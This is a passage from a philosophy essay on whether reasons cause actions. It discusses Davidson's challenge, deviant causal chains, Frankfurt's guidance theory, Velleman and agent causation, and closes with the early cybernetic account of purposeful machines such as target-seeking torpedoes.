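In later work he went further and denied that psychology could ever have strict laws, meaning laws with no exceptions and no clauses like "other things being equal". We cannot ascribe beliefs and desires to a person without treating her as largely rational, and he thought that this standard of rationality keeps psychological concepts from fitting into such laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that he rejected strict laws connecting mental states with each other as well as with physical states. But he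 still held that mental events cause physical ones and that causes require strict laws, so the mental events must also have physical descriptions under which the laws apply. He called this position anomalous monism. It holds that each mental event is a physical event, though no strict laws connect the two kinds.

The position is consistent, but it makes C2 very hard to check. Nobody knows the law that covers Amelie's journey, and often nobody can say which event set off an action. Kietzmann argues that we have no independent evidence that such an event always occurs. We believe it does because we accept C2, and we accept C2 because no other answer to Davidson's challenge seems available.

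### Knowing one's reason and fitting the story

Kietzmann finds one alternative in Anscombe. On this proposal, a person acts for the reason that figures in her practical knowledge. Amelie knows, without observing herself, that she is going to Chicago to meet Carol. She does not know in this way that she is going there to meet Steve, because that is not why she is going. She need not have reasoned her way to the trip beforehand. Defining her reason as one she *could* have reasoned from would not single it out, because she could equally have reasoned from the fact that Steve lives there.

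Davidson did not think people always have practical knowledge of what they do intentionally. He imagines someone pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies at once, unsure whether the bottom ones are legible. If they are, he has made ten legible copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing it. Kietzmann replies that such cases are marginal, because a person can usually look at the result and try again, and while he is still trying it remains true that he is making ten copies. This is a fair reply about carbon copies, but taking a penalty in football is an ordinary case in which a person gets only one attempt.

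Self-deception is a more serious problem. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble. He sincerely believes he is doing it to help her, but in fact he wants to appear generous and cannot admit it. If Adrian's reason is the one he takes himself to be acting on, then he gave the money to help Betty, which is the wrong answer. The causal theory handles this case easily. Davidson thought that a self-deceived person has a divided mind. On this view, Adrian's desire to help merely makes sense of what he did, while his desire to appear generous, in another part of his mind, caused it.

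Kietzmann supplements Anscombe with von Wright's writings from the mid-1970s onwards. Von Wright says that the effective reasons for an action are those "in whose light we understand the action". Normally the best way to find them is to ask the agent. But if Adrian gives lavishly in company and ignores every private appeal, his friends may reasonably reject his account of why he gives, because theirs fits better with the rest of his life. If they convince him, von Wright thinks, Adrian makes a new connection between his motives and what he did, rather than discovering a causal connection that had been there all along. Von Wright considers the new account truer only in the sense that it fits more of the facts about Adrian's life and character.

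Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, finds a similar answer in Wittgenstein. In a lecture, Wittgenstein imagined walking by a river with a student called Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and knocks him in. Taylor might have subconsciously hated him, or he might have been pointing at something. If a church steeple was in view, Taylor had never been unfriendly, and people knew him to be truthful, we would say that he was pointing, without needing to examine his brain.

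A causal theorist will object that this is an account of how we find out a person's reason, while Davidson wanted to know what makes it her reason. Queloz discusses an analogy William Child uses to make this point. A birdwatcher can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and how long it lasts, without seeing the bird, but the difference between the two songs is still that different birds produce them. Queloz answers that Child has shown only that our ordinary tests are compatible with a causal difference between the reason Amelie acted on and the one she didn't. To answer the non-causalist, Child would have to show that there must be such a difference.

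Von Wright also answered this objection by saying that we have to recognise a movement as an action, done for a reason, before we can ask what happened in the nerves and muscles to produce it. He concludes that the causal connection cannot be what makes the explanation by reasons true. But this does not follow. Doctors had to recognise measles by its rash before anyone could look for the virus, but the virus had been making people ill all along.

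Capraru has two objections to recent views of this kind, on which the reason for an action is whichever one makes the most sense of it. The first is that they portray people as too rational, since someone who puts off her work acts on a poor reason despite having a better one. Von Wright can probably reply that putting off work makes excellent sense in the life of a procrastinator. The second is harder to answer. We judge people partly by their motives, and if two observers with different information would make sense of a killing in different ways, it seems wrong that the killer's motive should depend on which of them we ask.

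Kietzmann finally uses Davidson's own theory of how we interpret other people against him. On that theory too, the interpreter looks for the most coherent story about a person's beliefs, desires and words, and never looks for causes. Kietzmann quotes Geert Keil's observation that Davidson picks out the most plausible reason and then just calls it the cause. This is a good point about method, since it shows that we do not use C2 to find out why people act, but it does not show that C2 is false.

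### For the purpose of meeting Carol

George Wilson answers the challenge much more directly. He proposes that an action is linked to the desire that explains it by being *for the purpose of* satisfying that desire. Amelie's journey was for the purpose of meeting Carol, not Steve.

The claim that people act for the purpose of something is hardly a rival to Davidson's view, since he could agree and then explain "for the purpose of" in terms of causes. But Speaks (2004), in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, thinks Wilson has a better answer. Davidson's primary reasons concern trips to Chicago in general, or at least trips that would bring Amelie to one of her friends, so something else has to tie them to the trip she actually took. For Wilson, Amelie's intention is about this particular trip. She intends *of this journey* that it will take her to Carol, and has no such intention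 about Steve. Because the intention is already about the action, Wilson doesn't need a causal relation to connect them.

This would answer the challenge if it explained what it is to intend something of one's own action. Wilson says it involves consciously directing the movement at the objective. Speaks points out that Wilson then cannot explain intentions in terms of beliefs and desires, as Davidson at first hoped to do. Speaks also wonders about things people do for their own sake, which do not seem to be for any further purpose.

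The driver with cramp from the previous section shows how much Wilson's account depends on the word "directing". As the cramp lifts his arm, he might think, "Good, let this be my signal". He now has a wish about this particular movement, but he still has not raised his arm. Wilson can correctly say that the driver was not directing the movement, but a causal theorist will reply that this is true because the wish had no influence on the arm.

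### What she would have done

Scott Sehon also explains actions by their purposes, and in 2016 he and Guido Löhrer addressed the challenge directly in their paper *The Davidsonian Challenge to the Non-Causalist*. Their approach relies mainly on counterfactuals, claims about what the agent would have done if things had been different. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, Sehon judges a proposed reason by whether the behaviour was an appropriate way for the agent to reach the goal, whether the goal was of value to her, and whether these facts support the right counterfactuals. In *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values* (2016), Löhrer likewise takes the teleological account to be about the values that actions realise.

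The goal of meeting Steve would satisfy the conditions of appropriateness and value, because Amelie likes Steve and travelling to Chicago is a sensible way to see him. Only the counterfactuals distinguish this goal from that of meeting Carol. If Amelie was directing her journey towards meeting Carol, then, other things being equal, she would have gone to Boston if Carol had been there, and she would still have gone to Chicago if Steve had been in Boston and Carol in Chicago.

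Sehon's test is better than the obvious one, which is whether the person would still have acted without the reason in question. Fritts defends a version of the obvious test in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, and Capraru has a counterexample to it. A man goes to the supermarket because avocados are cheap on Thursdays. He is also running out of yogurt, but he never thinks about it. If the avocado offer had been cancelled, he would have checked his shopping list, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway, but the cheap avocados were still his reason for going. Sehon's test seems to give the right result here. The man would have gone to a different shop if the cheap avocados had been there, but he would not have changed his route if the yogurt had been somewhere else.

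But what makes counterfactuals like these true? A glass on a shelf would have broken if somebody had knocked it off, and that is true because of how the glass is made. Similarly, a causal theorist will say that Amelie would have gone to Boston because her wish to meet Carol was moving her, and it would have moved her there too. If that is right, Sehon's test works only because it detects causes.

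Wilson replies that no further explanation is possible, because it is a fundamental fact about agents that they will not even try to do something unless they think it might promote one of their objectives. Capraru objects that this covers only half of what needs explaining. The other half is why Amelie would probably have stayed at home if she had had a strong enough reason to. The meaning of "agent" alone cannot explain this, since people often fail to do what they have most reason to do. Capraru's example is someone who, after sleeping badly, eats a whole meringue pie that he had meant to share with his dinner guests, and who behaves sensibly again once he has slept. Because his good sense depends on sleep, it does not seem to be a fundamental fact about the universe.

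Sehon resists the causal explanation for a different reason. He accepts that every purposive action has a causal story behind it, but he thinks these stories have nothing in common that physical science could identify. Capraru answers that they might have something in common at the level of cognitive science. Similarly, biologists do not expect physics to define natural selection, but they do not conclude that adaptation has nothing to do with causes.

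Ten years before his paper with Sehon, Löhrer judged the dispute a stalemate in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen* (2006). In his view, causal theorists could not say in causal terms which causal routes were the wrong ones, and teleologists had trouble with counterfactual situations.

Capraru turns the question about counterfactuals into a new challenge that does not depend on cases where someone has two reasons. People very often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons much better than by chance. If reasons do not cause actions, this looks like an enormous coincidence. A non-causalist could say that something else causes both, but then she has to say what it is. Or she could say that our *intentions* cause our actions, and that we form them in the light of our reasons. But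 "in the light of" is a metaphor, and if it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons still cause actions indirectly.

This seems to me a stronger argument than Davidson's, and Capraru, who defends the causal theory, thinks that opponents such as Wilson and Carl Ginet have plausibly met the original challenge. Ginet's answer is that an intention accompanying Amelie's journey picks out her reason, whether or not the intention causes the journey. But the new argument is about actions in general. It supports the view that our reasons make a causal difference to what we do, but it is less clear that causing an action is what makes something the reason for it. Capraru replies that if reasons always cause the actions we do for them, but some other relation makes them the reasons, then somebody needs to explain why causation and that relation always occur together.

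### How broad is "cause"?

Part of this dispute is about the word "cause". Wilson notes that people sometimes use it to mean something like a rational ground, and he does not think non-causalists need to deny that reasons are causes in that sense. They deny that reasons cause actions in the sense studied by the physical sciences, where causation is a relation between events or states.

Davidson's readers often conflate the claim that reasons are causes with the claim that explaining an action by a reason is a way of explaining it causally. In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013), Alvarez points out that some philosophers accept the second claim without the first. She gives the example of someone who waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. The gardener's reason is a fact about water, not a state of her mind. She has to know the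 fact to act on it, but this does not make her knowledge her reason.

Queloz uses the same separation to propose a way to reconcile the two sides. On a narrow conception, a causal explanation has to name the event that did the causing, or at least point to it. On a wide conception, it only has to mention something that helps us understand why the cause had that effect. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is a causal explanation in the wide sense, because the glass's fragility explains why a blow broke it. In the same way, "Amelie went because she wanted to meet Carol" could be a causal explanation if some event, such as reading a message from Carol, caused her to set off, and her wanting to see Carol explains why the message had that effect. Wittgenstein's followers could then still say that reasons are not causes, and Davidson's that reasons explain actions causally.

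Other non-causalists have moved in this direction. In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland tells Sehon that many everyday explanations of behaviour are causal, though not in the sense that explanations in physics are. Davidson could probably have accepted this compromise too. Queloz quotes a late remark of his that beliefs and intentions "are not little entities lodged in the brain".

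But the settlement does not tell us what makes it true that Amelie went to meet Carol and not Steve. Stoutland once suggested that the difference between Davidson and von Wright was marginal and mostly verbal. Kietzmann disagrees, and Adrian's case suggests that he is right. For Davidson, when Adrian handed over the money, it was already a fact that he was doing it to look generous. For von Wright, the truth of that explanation depends on how well it fits into a story that Adrian and his interpreters could come to agree on. These views differ however we define "cause", and Davidson's seems closer to what most of us believe about Adrian, since we would say that a friend who worked out his motive years later had discovered something that was already true when he handed over the money.

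Sehon and Wilson can agree with Davidson that Adrian was directing his gift at looking generous all along, and that he would have kept his money if nobody could have heard about it. They can even allow that his vanity made a causal difference. But they deny that being directed at a goal *consists in* having causes of the right kind. Davidson could refute them by specifying the right kind, but ten years after "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" he wrote that he despaired of spelling it out.

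## Which causal chains produce actions?

Davidson despaired because a reason can cause the movement it favours without the movement being an action. Philosophers call the route from reason to movement in such cases a deviant causal chain. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. They favoured loosening it and caused it to loosen, so the case satisfies both of Davidson's conditions from 1963 (C1 and C2). But the climber neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally.

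The same problem arises in the case of the driver with cramp. Suppose he is so anxious to warn the van's driver that his anxiety brings on the cramp. Then his intention does cause his arm to go up, but he still has not raised it.

In Davidson's other example, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man tries to shoot someone dead. The bullet goes very wide, but the shot frightens some wild pigs, which stampede and kill the person he was aiming at. The man wanted his victim dead, and his attempt caused the death, but he did not kill him intentionally.

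The marksman acted, because he fired the gun on purpose, but his plan failed. Something went wrong between the gun and the victim, and the result he wanted came about by another route. The climber's case is a failure of action, because something went wrong between his mind and his hand, and he did not let go of the rope intentionally under any description. His case is the bigger problem for a causal theory of action, since the theory seems to count a mere event as an action. The marksman only shows that the theory needs to be more careful about which results of an action are intentional. The plan also fails in Roderick Chisholm's example, in which a killer driving into town to shoot his victim runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the victim.

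### Leaving no room for nerves

An obvious repair is to require that nothing come between the intention and the movement. Alfred Mele, a causal theorist, distinguishes distal intentions, such as an intention to go to the dentist next week, from proximal intentions, which are intentions to do something now. He requires that a proximal intention directly trigger the movement and then sustain it.

This seems to deal with the climber. Either he never formed an intention to let go now, or he formed one and the nervousness it caused came between the intention and the movement. Nervousness also comes in between in Mele's example of a philosopher who intends to knock over his water glass to distract a commentator. The thought makes him so nervous that his hand twitches and knocks the glass over.

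But something always comes between an intention and a movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the requirement that an intention cause a movement directly was meant to exclude cases like that of a woman who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm, since she moves only the right arm directly. Ordinarily, though, muscle contractions cause an arm to move, and on Davidson's view the agent contracts those muscles intentionally, under the description "doing something that causes the arm to move". An ordinary raised arm would therefore fail the test too. Mele can avoid this by saying that the action starts in the brain and includes everything from there to the moving arm. Löhrer reports Scott Sehon's objection that there is then no gap in the nervous philosopher's case either, because a state of nerves is also a series of events in the brain and body, each leading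 directly to the next.

Mele later answered by imagining creatures rather like us, in whom we can describe the physiological process that normally leads from intention to movement. When such a creature forms a proximal intention, its motor cortex sends signals that specify which muscles should move and how. Nervousness produces no such signals, so a creature whose hand merely trembles from nervousness has not acted.

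Löhrer thinks this is too narrow because nerves sometimes help. Drawing on an example of George Wilson's, he points out that a choir singer may need the tension of a concert to stay in tune, and she still sings intentionally. Mele could reply that her nerves only improve a performance that her motor cortex is controlling anyway. Sehon's example of a pianist playing a very fast run is harder for Mele to answer. The pianist plays the run intentionally even if her initial intention stops having any effect before she reaches the last note. Mele's condition seems to imply that either those last notes are not part of her action or her fingers should have stopped.

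### Would a different intention have made a different movement?

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop require, roughly, that if the agent had intended something slightly different, or had known something different about his situation, his movement would have differed to match. A driver who means to hold his arm straight out does so, and he would have bent it upwards if he had meant to.

The climber fails this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he would not have released his hands any differently if the rope had been stickier, and would not have changed what he was doing if he had realised that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. The thought that made him nervous was very specific, but many other frightening thoughts would have loosened his grip in much the same way.

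Markus Schlosser makes a related proposal that an intention must cause the movement "in virtue of its content". *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) discusses this proposal and an objection from Torbjörn Tännsjö. Schlosser thinks the climber's intention does not meet this condition, because it causes the movement through nervousness, which has no content. Tännsjö replies that when somebody kicks a ball, many of the small movements of her leg are not responses to the content of her wish either. A causal theorist could accept that the kicker did not intentionally lift her leg by exactly twelve centimetres, but the kicker would probably say, if asked, that she meant to do whatever kicking the ball required.

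Di Nucci also questions Schlosser's step from "the nerves have no content" to "the content did not cause the movement". This is a good point, since the content of the climber's thought, that he could drop a man to his death, is presumably what unnerved him. Sensitivity is a better requirement than Schlosser's because it requires the content to shape the details of the movement, not just to matter at some point in the causal chain.

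Suppose a climber's nervous reactions did match the details. His hands trembled more when the rope was sticky, stopped when he noticed the latch, and in general did whatever he intended, all because of his nerves. It would be odd to insist that he never does anything with his hands. We would probably conclude that nervousness is how his body carries out his intentions, so his case may not be an objection to the sensitivity condition.

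Peacocke's own example of a knowledgeable neurophysiologist is a harder case. She reads a patient's intentions from his brain, decides to go along with them, and stimulates his nerves so that his body moves just as he intends. Yet she seems to be the one moving it. Peacocke therefore added that the chain must not pass through another person's intentions. This condition gives the right verdict, but it is an exception written for one kind of case and may exclude too much. Bishop looked instead at whether information about the movement, while it is under way, returns to the agent's own mind or to someone else's.

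### Frankfurt's spider

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argues that whether a movement is an action depends on whether it is under the person's guidance as it occurs. He criticizes causal theorists for distinguishing actions from mere events by what happened beforehand, since the two then need not differ at all while they are going on.

Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. The widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive, but a mechanism in the eye guides it and the person does not. Frankfurt holds that behaviour is an action when the agent guides it.

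An agent can guide a movement without adjusting it. Frankfurt imagines a driver who lets his car coast downhill because he is happy with its speed and direction. The driver is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so. The pianist likewise guides her fingers, because she would have corrected them if they had started to go wrong. The climber has no such control over his grip as it slips, so his letting go of the rope is not an action.

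Frankfurt draws the same distinction for spiders. When a spider walks across a table, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them, the legs move but the spider does not move them. As the teaching site *Mind and Reality* sets out the argument, the contrast between actions and mere happenings is the same in spiders as in people. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate, so intentions cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in people either.

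Both premises are open to question. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions whether spiders lack intentions, citing a review of spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, so it is not obvious that they have no intentions. Even if spiders have none, the contrast may be the same in spiders and people only at a very general level. Lifting a cup and lifting a heavy box are both lifting, but this doesn't show that the difference between lifting the cup on purpose and by accident has nothing to do with intention. If action has to be intentional under some description, a spider without intentions is active but performs no actions. Frankfurt would regard that as a reason to change the definition.

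The main example used to support guidance also creates a problem for it. In the earlier case, a cramp lifts the driver's arm at the junction and he thinks, "Good, let this be my signal". Suppose he could easily pull the arm down with his other hand, and is ready to do so if the van seems to misunderstand. Like the man in the coasting car, he is satisfied with what is happening and able to intervene, but he did not raise his arm. Perhaps he is intentionally leaving it up, which would be a different kind of action. If so, being ready to interfere with a movement is not enough to make the movement something one does.

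Very quick movements pose the opposite problem. Someone who flicks a crumb off a table may finish before she can correct the movement. Frankfurt could say that she guided the flick by setting it up properly, but then the flick's causes matter after all.

Di Nucci wants to replace the causal theory with an account based on guidance. He notes that both of Davidson's examples depend on a lack of control, since the climber has lost control of his hand and nobody can control a herd of wild pigs. If control is necessary for intentional action, having the right mental causes is not sufficient. He allows that guidance may itself consist of causal mechanisms, and that desires and intentions may play some causal role in it, but he rejects identifying an action's causes with mental states that have just the right content. To avoid defining action in terms of a further action, he also has to explain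 how guiding differs from doing something. He answers that guidance is a passive form of control, which consists in being able to intervene.

The two sides are therefore much closer than the word "replace" suggests. Many causal theorists now accept that action requires guidance, and they explain guidance causally. Kieran Setiya, for example, says that in a basic action the agent's desire both causes the behaviour and continues to guide it towards its object. Others look for guidance in more specific mechanisms: Wayne Wu in attention, Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie in fine-grained motor intentions, and Joshua Shepherd in whatever makes behaviour flexible. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises the versions of Frankfurt's theory that do without mental causes. It recommends taking up his other claim, that actions and mere movements differ in themselves, and finds a better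 basis for it in Anscombe.

### Killing by the planned route

None of this helps with the marksman, because he did guide his own movements. The usual repair is to require that what happens match the agent's plan. David Armstrong proposed an early version, which requires the causal chain to correspond at least roughly to the agent's practical reasoning. The marksman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, that the bullet would hit his victim, and that the wound would be fatal. His reasoning did not include the pigs, so the actual chain did not match it.

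Mele and Paul Moser later built a fuller version into a definition of intentional action. In outline, the agent must follow a plan contained in her intention. What happens must not diverge much from what her evidence made likely, unless she is reliably skilled at doing the thing in that way. Her own control must make the route she takes a reliable way of getting the result.

The climber's plan would exclude what happened to him if he had intended to open his fingers calmly at the count of three. But most people have no plan for how to open their fingers. Bishop thinks that some movements are too basic for a plan to include how to make them, so a match with the plan cannot distinguish the climber who lets go from the one whose hand slips.

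Di Nucci finds a problem in the marksman's case as well. Suppose we say that the marksman intended the bullet to hit his victim in the chest. It does, but she is wearing a bulletproof vest, and the impact knocks her onto a knife, which kills her. To exclude this case, we have to add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill her. Di Nucci thinks we could keep adding such details until we were attributing plans to people that are far too detailed for anyone to have. He also argues that adding these details changes the example, since intending to shoot someone dead by a particular route is different from just intending to shoot her dead.

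The charge of changing the example is unconvincing, because people normally have some idea of how they will do something. The marksman would be very surprised to hear about the pigs. The definition requires only a rough match, so it makes no difference if the bullet enters an inch to the left of where he aimed. We can accept that there is no sharp line between a slight deviation and a large one.

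Di Nucci's other case is stronger because the outcome matches the plan perfectly. Ian plans the bullet's path through Jen's head in detail and shoots at her. The bullet is going astray when an invisible superhero guides it along exactly the path Ian planned. Di Nucci denies that Ian killed Jen, let alone that he killed her intentionally. Mele and Moser can appeal to their requirement of reliable control, since Ian's shot was bad and he had no reason to expect such help, but then that requirement excludes the case, rather than any mismatch with the plan.

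### Why Davidson gave up

Davidson was unsure whether Armstrong could solve the marksman's case, but he thought the climber's was insurmountable. Requiring the want and the belief to first cause a further want, to loosen the hold, does not help. We would then have to ask how they caused this new want and how it caused the hand to move, and the answer to either question could be nervousness. In 1963 Davidson had believed he could define "the right way" without circularity. By 1978 he called his own account of acting with an intention "incomplete and unsatisfactory".

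Davidson also had a more general reason for doubt. If somebody completed the list of conditions, we could say that whenever a person's beliefs and desires meet them, she performs a certain kind of intentional action. We would then have a law, and would no longer need the words "cause" or "in the right way". As Davidson put it, "unavoidable mention of causality is a cloak for ignorance". But he thought there were no strict laws about beliefs and desires. A supposed law in psychological terms would look true by definition, and we would not find one in physical terms that covered exactly the intentional actions. On his view, then, we should expect attempts to exclude deviant chains to fail.

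He still accepted the causal theory. He held that acting for a reason involves nothing beyond desires, beliefs, movements and the causal relations between them, even if nobody can define it in those terms. Similarly, we can know that every banknote is a physical object without being able to define money in physical terms.

His opponents draw a stronger conclusion. Löhrer argues that nature contains causes and effects but no right or wrong ones. He thinks the chain from the climber's thought to his slipping hand is normal physiology, and deviates only from what someone would have to do to let go on purpose. Wilson takes the repeated failures as evidence that the whole project of explaining purposes causally has failed.

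But a long series of failed definitions is weak evidence against a theory of what something is, since philosophers have rarely succeeded in defining anything. Löhrer himself argues that teleologists face a parallel problem about actions that reach their goal by the wrong route. The conditions above are also progress, since sensitivity and guidance both explain why the climber did not act, and most of the remaining problem cases involve somebody else taking over.

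### Norm and the Martians

Mele used a case of this kind against the teleologists in 2000. A man called Norm is climbing a ladder to fetch his hat while Martians watch him. They wait until he has begun some routine activity, read his mind to check that he plans to continue, and then take control. They shut down parts of his brain so that he cannot even try to move, and work his muscles with rays. If he changes his plan, they immediately give control back. When Norm is halfway up the ladder, they take over, and his body climbs the next few rungs exactly as he planned, without his noticing that anything has happened.

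Mele thinks Norm is not climbing during those few rungs. Yet his body is moving towards something he values, by a sensible route, and the counterfactuals Sehon relies on seem true. If Norm had come to believe his hat was in the garage, his body would not have kept going up the ladder. So Mele says a teleologist cannot explain why Norm's movements are not directed at fetching the hat. Löhrer suspects that Mele, with this kind of objection, is just repeating the causal theorist's demand for a causal explanation.

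Sehon replies by considering what could have happened in other situations. The Martians have their own purposes, and they make Norm's body follow his plan only while this suits them. If they had become bored, or if Norm had wanted something they disliked, they could have moved his legs differently. So his movements do not depend on his goals in the way that an ordinary climber's do, and a teleologist can agree that Norm is not climbing.

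This is a reasonable reply to the story as Mele tells it, but it makes Norm's agency depend on how reliable the Martians are. Suppose they have sworn to carry out his plans forever, whatever he wants. On Sehon's test, Norm then seems to be climbing the ladder. Some will find this absurd. Others will compare Norm to a paralysed woman whose brain implant reads the movements she intends and drives a robotic arm. When the arm lifts a cup, it is natural to say she lifted it.

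The causal theory does not obviously handle Norm's case better. Norm's intention helps to cause his movements, because the Martians read it and act on it. To say that he is not climbing, a causal theorist must treat this causal route as deviant, and so needs one of the repairs. Mele's opponents can fairly object that the case he uses against them is also a problem for him.

Frankfurt's idea suggests a better test, which is to ask who corrects the movement when something goes wrong. When the paralysed woman sees the cup tilt, she changes what she is trying to do, and the robotic arm follows. But the Martians have stopped Norm from trying to do anything. If the ladder wobbles and his plan stays the same, they have to notice and shift his weight. Because they make the adjustments, they are climbing the ladder with Norm's body, even if he agrees with where they are going and they would let him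 go if he changed his mind. If they only passed on his corrections, as the implant does for the woman, there would be much more reason to say that he was climbing.

When someone else controls a person's body, its movements can be part of an action that isn't that person's. Similarly, when a driving instructor grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist, the instructor steers the car, even if the learner was about to turn the same way.

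Di Nucci thinks this creates a conflict within Frankfurt's own work. In 1969, Frankfurt imagined someone who will take over a man's brain if, and only if, the man is about to decide against doing a certain thing. The man decides to do it on his own, and the controller never interferes. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible for what he did although he could not have done otherwise. But if an action needs the agent's guidance, nothing that happened after the controller took over would have been the man's action. So he could have avoided the action, even though he could not have avoided the movements. Davidson had made a similar point in 1973. If the man's own reasons had been missing, alien forces might have caused the same movements, but he would not have made them intentionally. So it was still up to him whether he did it intentionally.

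### If states cause the movement, who acts?

David Velleman objects to the causal theory even in cases without deviant causal chains. "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) calls it the standard story of human action, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. Velleman complains that things happen inside the person in this story, but she does not do anything. His problem is that "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", a phrase that *Agency and Alienation* quotes.

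A simple reply is that a person does things by having parts that do them. She digests her dinner when her stomach digests it, and nobody thinks this leaves her out. Likewise, if her desires and beliefs produce a movement in the right way, perhaps that just is her making the movement.

Velleman agrees that some account of this kind must be right, but thinks the standard story picks the wrong parts. He describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. They quarrel and part in anger. Later the man realises that he had wanted to end the friendship and had unknowingly decided to do so. His desire caused the decision, which caused his hurtful remarks, but he may feel that his resentment was speaking, not him. An addict may feel similarly about the craving that takes him to his dealer. In such cases the standard story seems complete, but the person does not play the role he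 plays when he acts wholeheartedly.

Velleman thinks that an agent's part in action is to consider her motives and add her own weight to the ones that provide the better reasons. He looks for a mental state that plays this part. It cannot be a motive she can step back from and review, because then she, rather than the state, would be doing the reviewing. This excludes one of Frankfurt's proposals, that she acts when she is moved by a desire she wants to be moved by. As Gary Watson pointed out, a person can feel detached from a higher-order desire as easily as from an ordinary one. Velleman says the same about a person's values.

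Velleman's own answer is the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he also describes as a desire to do what makes sense. An agent cannot step back from this desire in the same way, because she would have to look for reasons for and against it, and the desire is what makes her look for reasons. When this desire adds its force to her wish to keep a promise, and she keeps the promise, Velleman counts this as the agent adding her own weight.

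Velleman's proposal is ingenious, but it seems to use one desire for two jobs. A wish to act for *some* reason may be inseparable from being an agent, but it does not help an agent choose between two reasons. A wish to act for the *best* reason would help, but people can lose that wish and still act, as when somebody gives up on being sensible and eats the whole pie. Velleman's account is also about wholehearted action. The man who insulted his friend meant his remarks to hurt, so he may have acted, as the standard story holds, even if Velleman is right that something was missing. The desire does not resolve the climber's case either, since a wish to do what makes sense could unnerve him too.

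*Agency and Alienation*, by Jennifer Hornsby, rejects the search for the causal chains that produce actions. She thinks we lose sight of agents because we start from a conception of explanation that allows only states and events. In her view, we should look for agents in the world they inhabit, not among the workings of their minds.

Defenders of agent causation take the objection more literally. They say that the person herself causes an action, or the movement it involves, and they do not mean this as shorthand for causation by states and events in her. In Chisholm's 1964 version, when a man moves his arm, he causes an event in his brain, which causes the rest, and no other event causes him to cause it. On this view, the climber did not act when his hand opened, because his thoughts caused it to open and he himself did not.

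It is hard to say how a man's causing an event differs from the event's just happening. Chisholm replied that it is equally hard to say how one event's causing another differs from the second merely following the first. An older objection, from C. D. Broad, concerns timing. The driver has existed for forty years, so his existence does not explain why his arm goes up now. If we add that he has just noticed the junction, we seem to be citing an event again.

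Himmelreich's *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem* compares Velleman's kind of worry with a problem in the philosophy of mind. If events in the brain are enough to cause a movement, there seems to be nothing left for the mind to do. One reply is that a sufficient cause does not always exclude another, and Himmelreich notes that philosophers have paid much less attention to this reply when it is applied to agents. It would allow both the driver and his wish to signal to cause the same movement.

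Maria Alvarez and Hyman gave a very different version of agent causation in 1998. They take the driver's action to be his causing of the movement, so they deny that he causes the action itself. Erasmus Mayr (2011) agrees with Chisholm that agency involves causation by a person, but argues that this causation is not essentially different from the way other substances cause changes, as when an acid dissolves a metal. These versions make agent causation much less mysterious, but also too common to explain what is special about the driver. The climber dropped his companion in the same sense that an acid dissolves a metal, since his hand opened, so Hyman and Mayr still need to explain why he did not do it intentionally.

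## Can a machine have a purpose without an intention?

On the teleological account, an action's goal explains it, and some machines seem to have goals although few people believe that they intend anything. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made the classic case for purposeful machines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They argued that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in its own right, and not just because somebody built it to sink ships. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

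### Torpedoes, clocks and glasses of water

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object only through its inputs and outputs. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone behaves passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in space or time to another object or event.

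They deny that all machines are purposeful in this sense. Nobody designs a roulette wheel to end up on a particular number. A clock's hands do not move towards any particular final condition, so its only purpose is the one its makers and users give it. A gun can hit a target, but it can also fire at random. The torpedo is different because signals from the target steer it. If it drifts to the left, the signals come from further to the right, and it turns right. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the next movement and so reduces the error.

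"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats negative feedback as a requirement for all purposeful behaviour, but it also describes a snake striking at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the strike. These claims are consistent if the feedback can come earlier, while the snake is taking aim. Frankfurt's guidance theory needed a similar allowance for movements as quick as flicking a crumb off a table.

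Their best evidence that people work in a similar way comes from patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. A machine that corrects its errors too strongly will overshoot, correct the overshoot even more strongly, and swing further and further from its target. A cerebellar patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

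This comparison supports the view that voluntary movements depend on feedback, but not that feedback makes them voluntary. The patient is trying to drink and lifts the glass intentionally, even though his feedback is failing. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves say that a person who acts voluntarily selects a purpose, such as drinking, and the muscles follow. The torpedo makes no such selection, since its builders chose its target.

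### Matches that are not there

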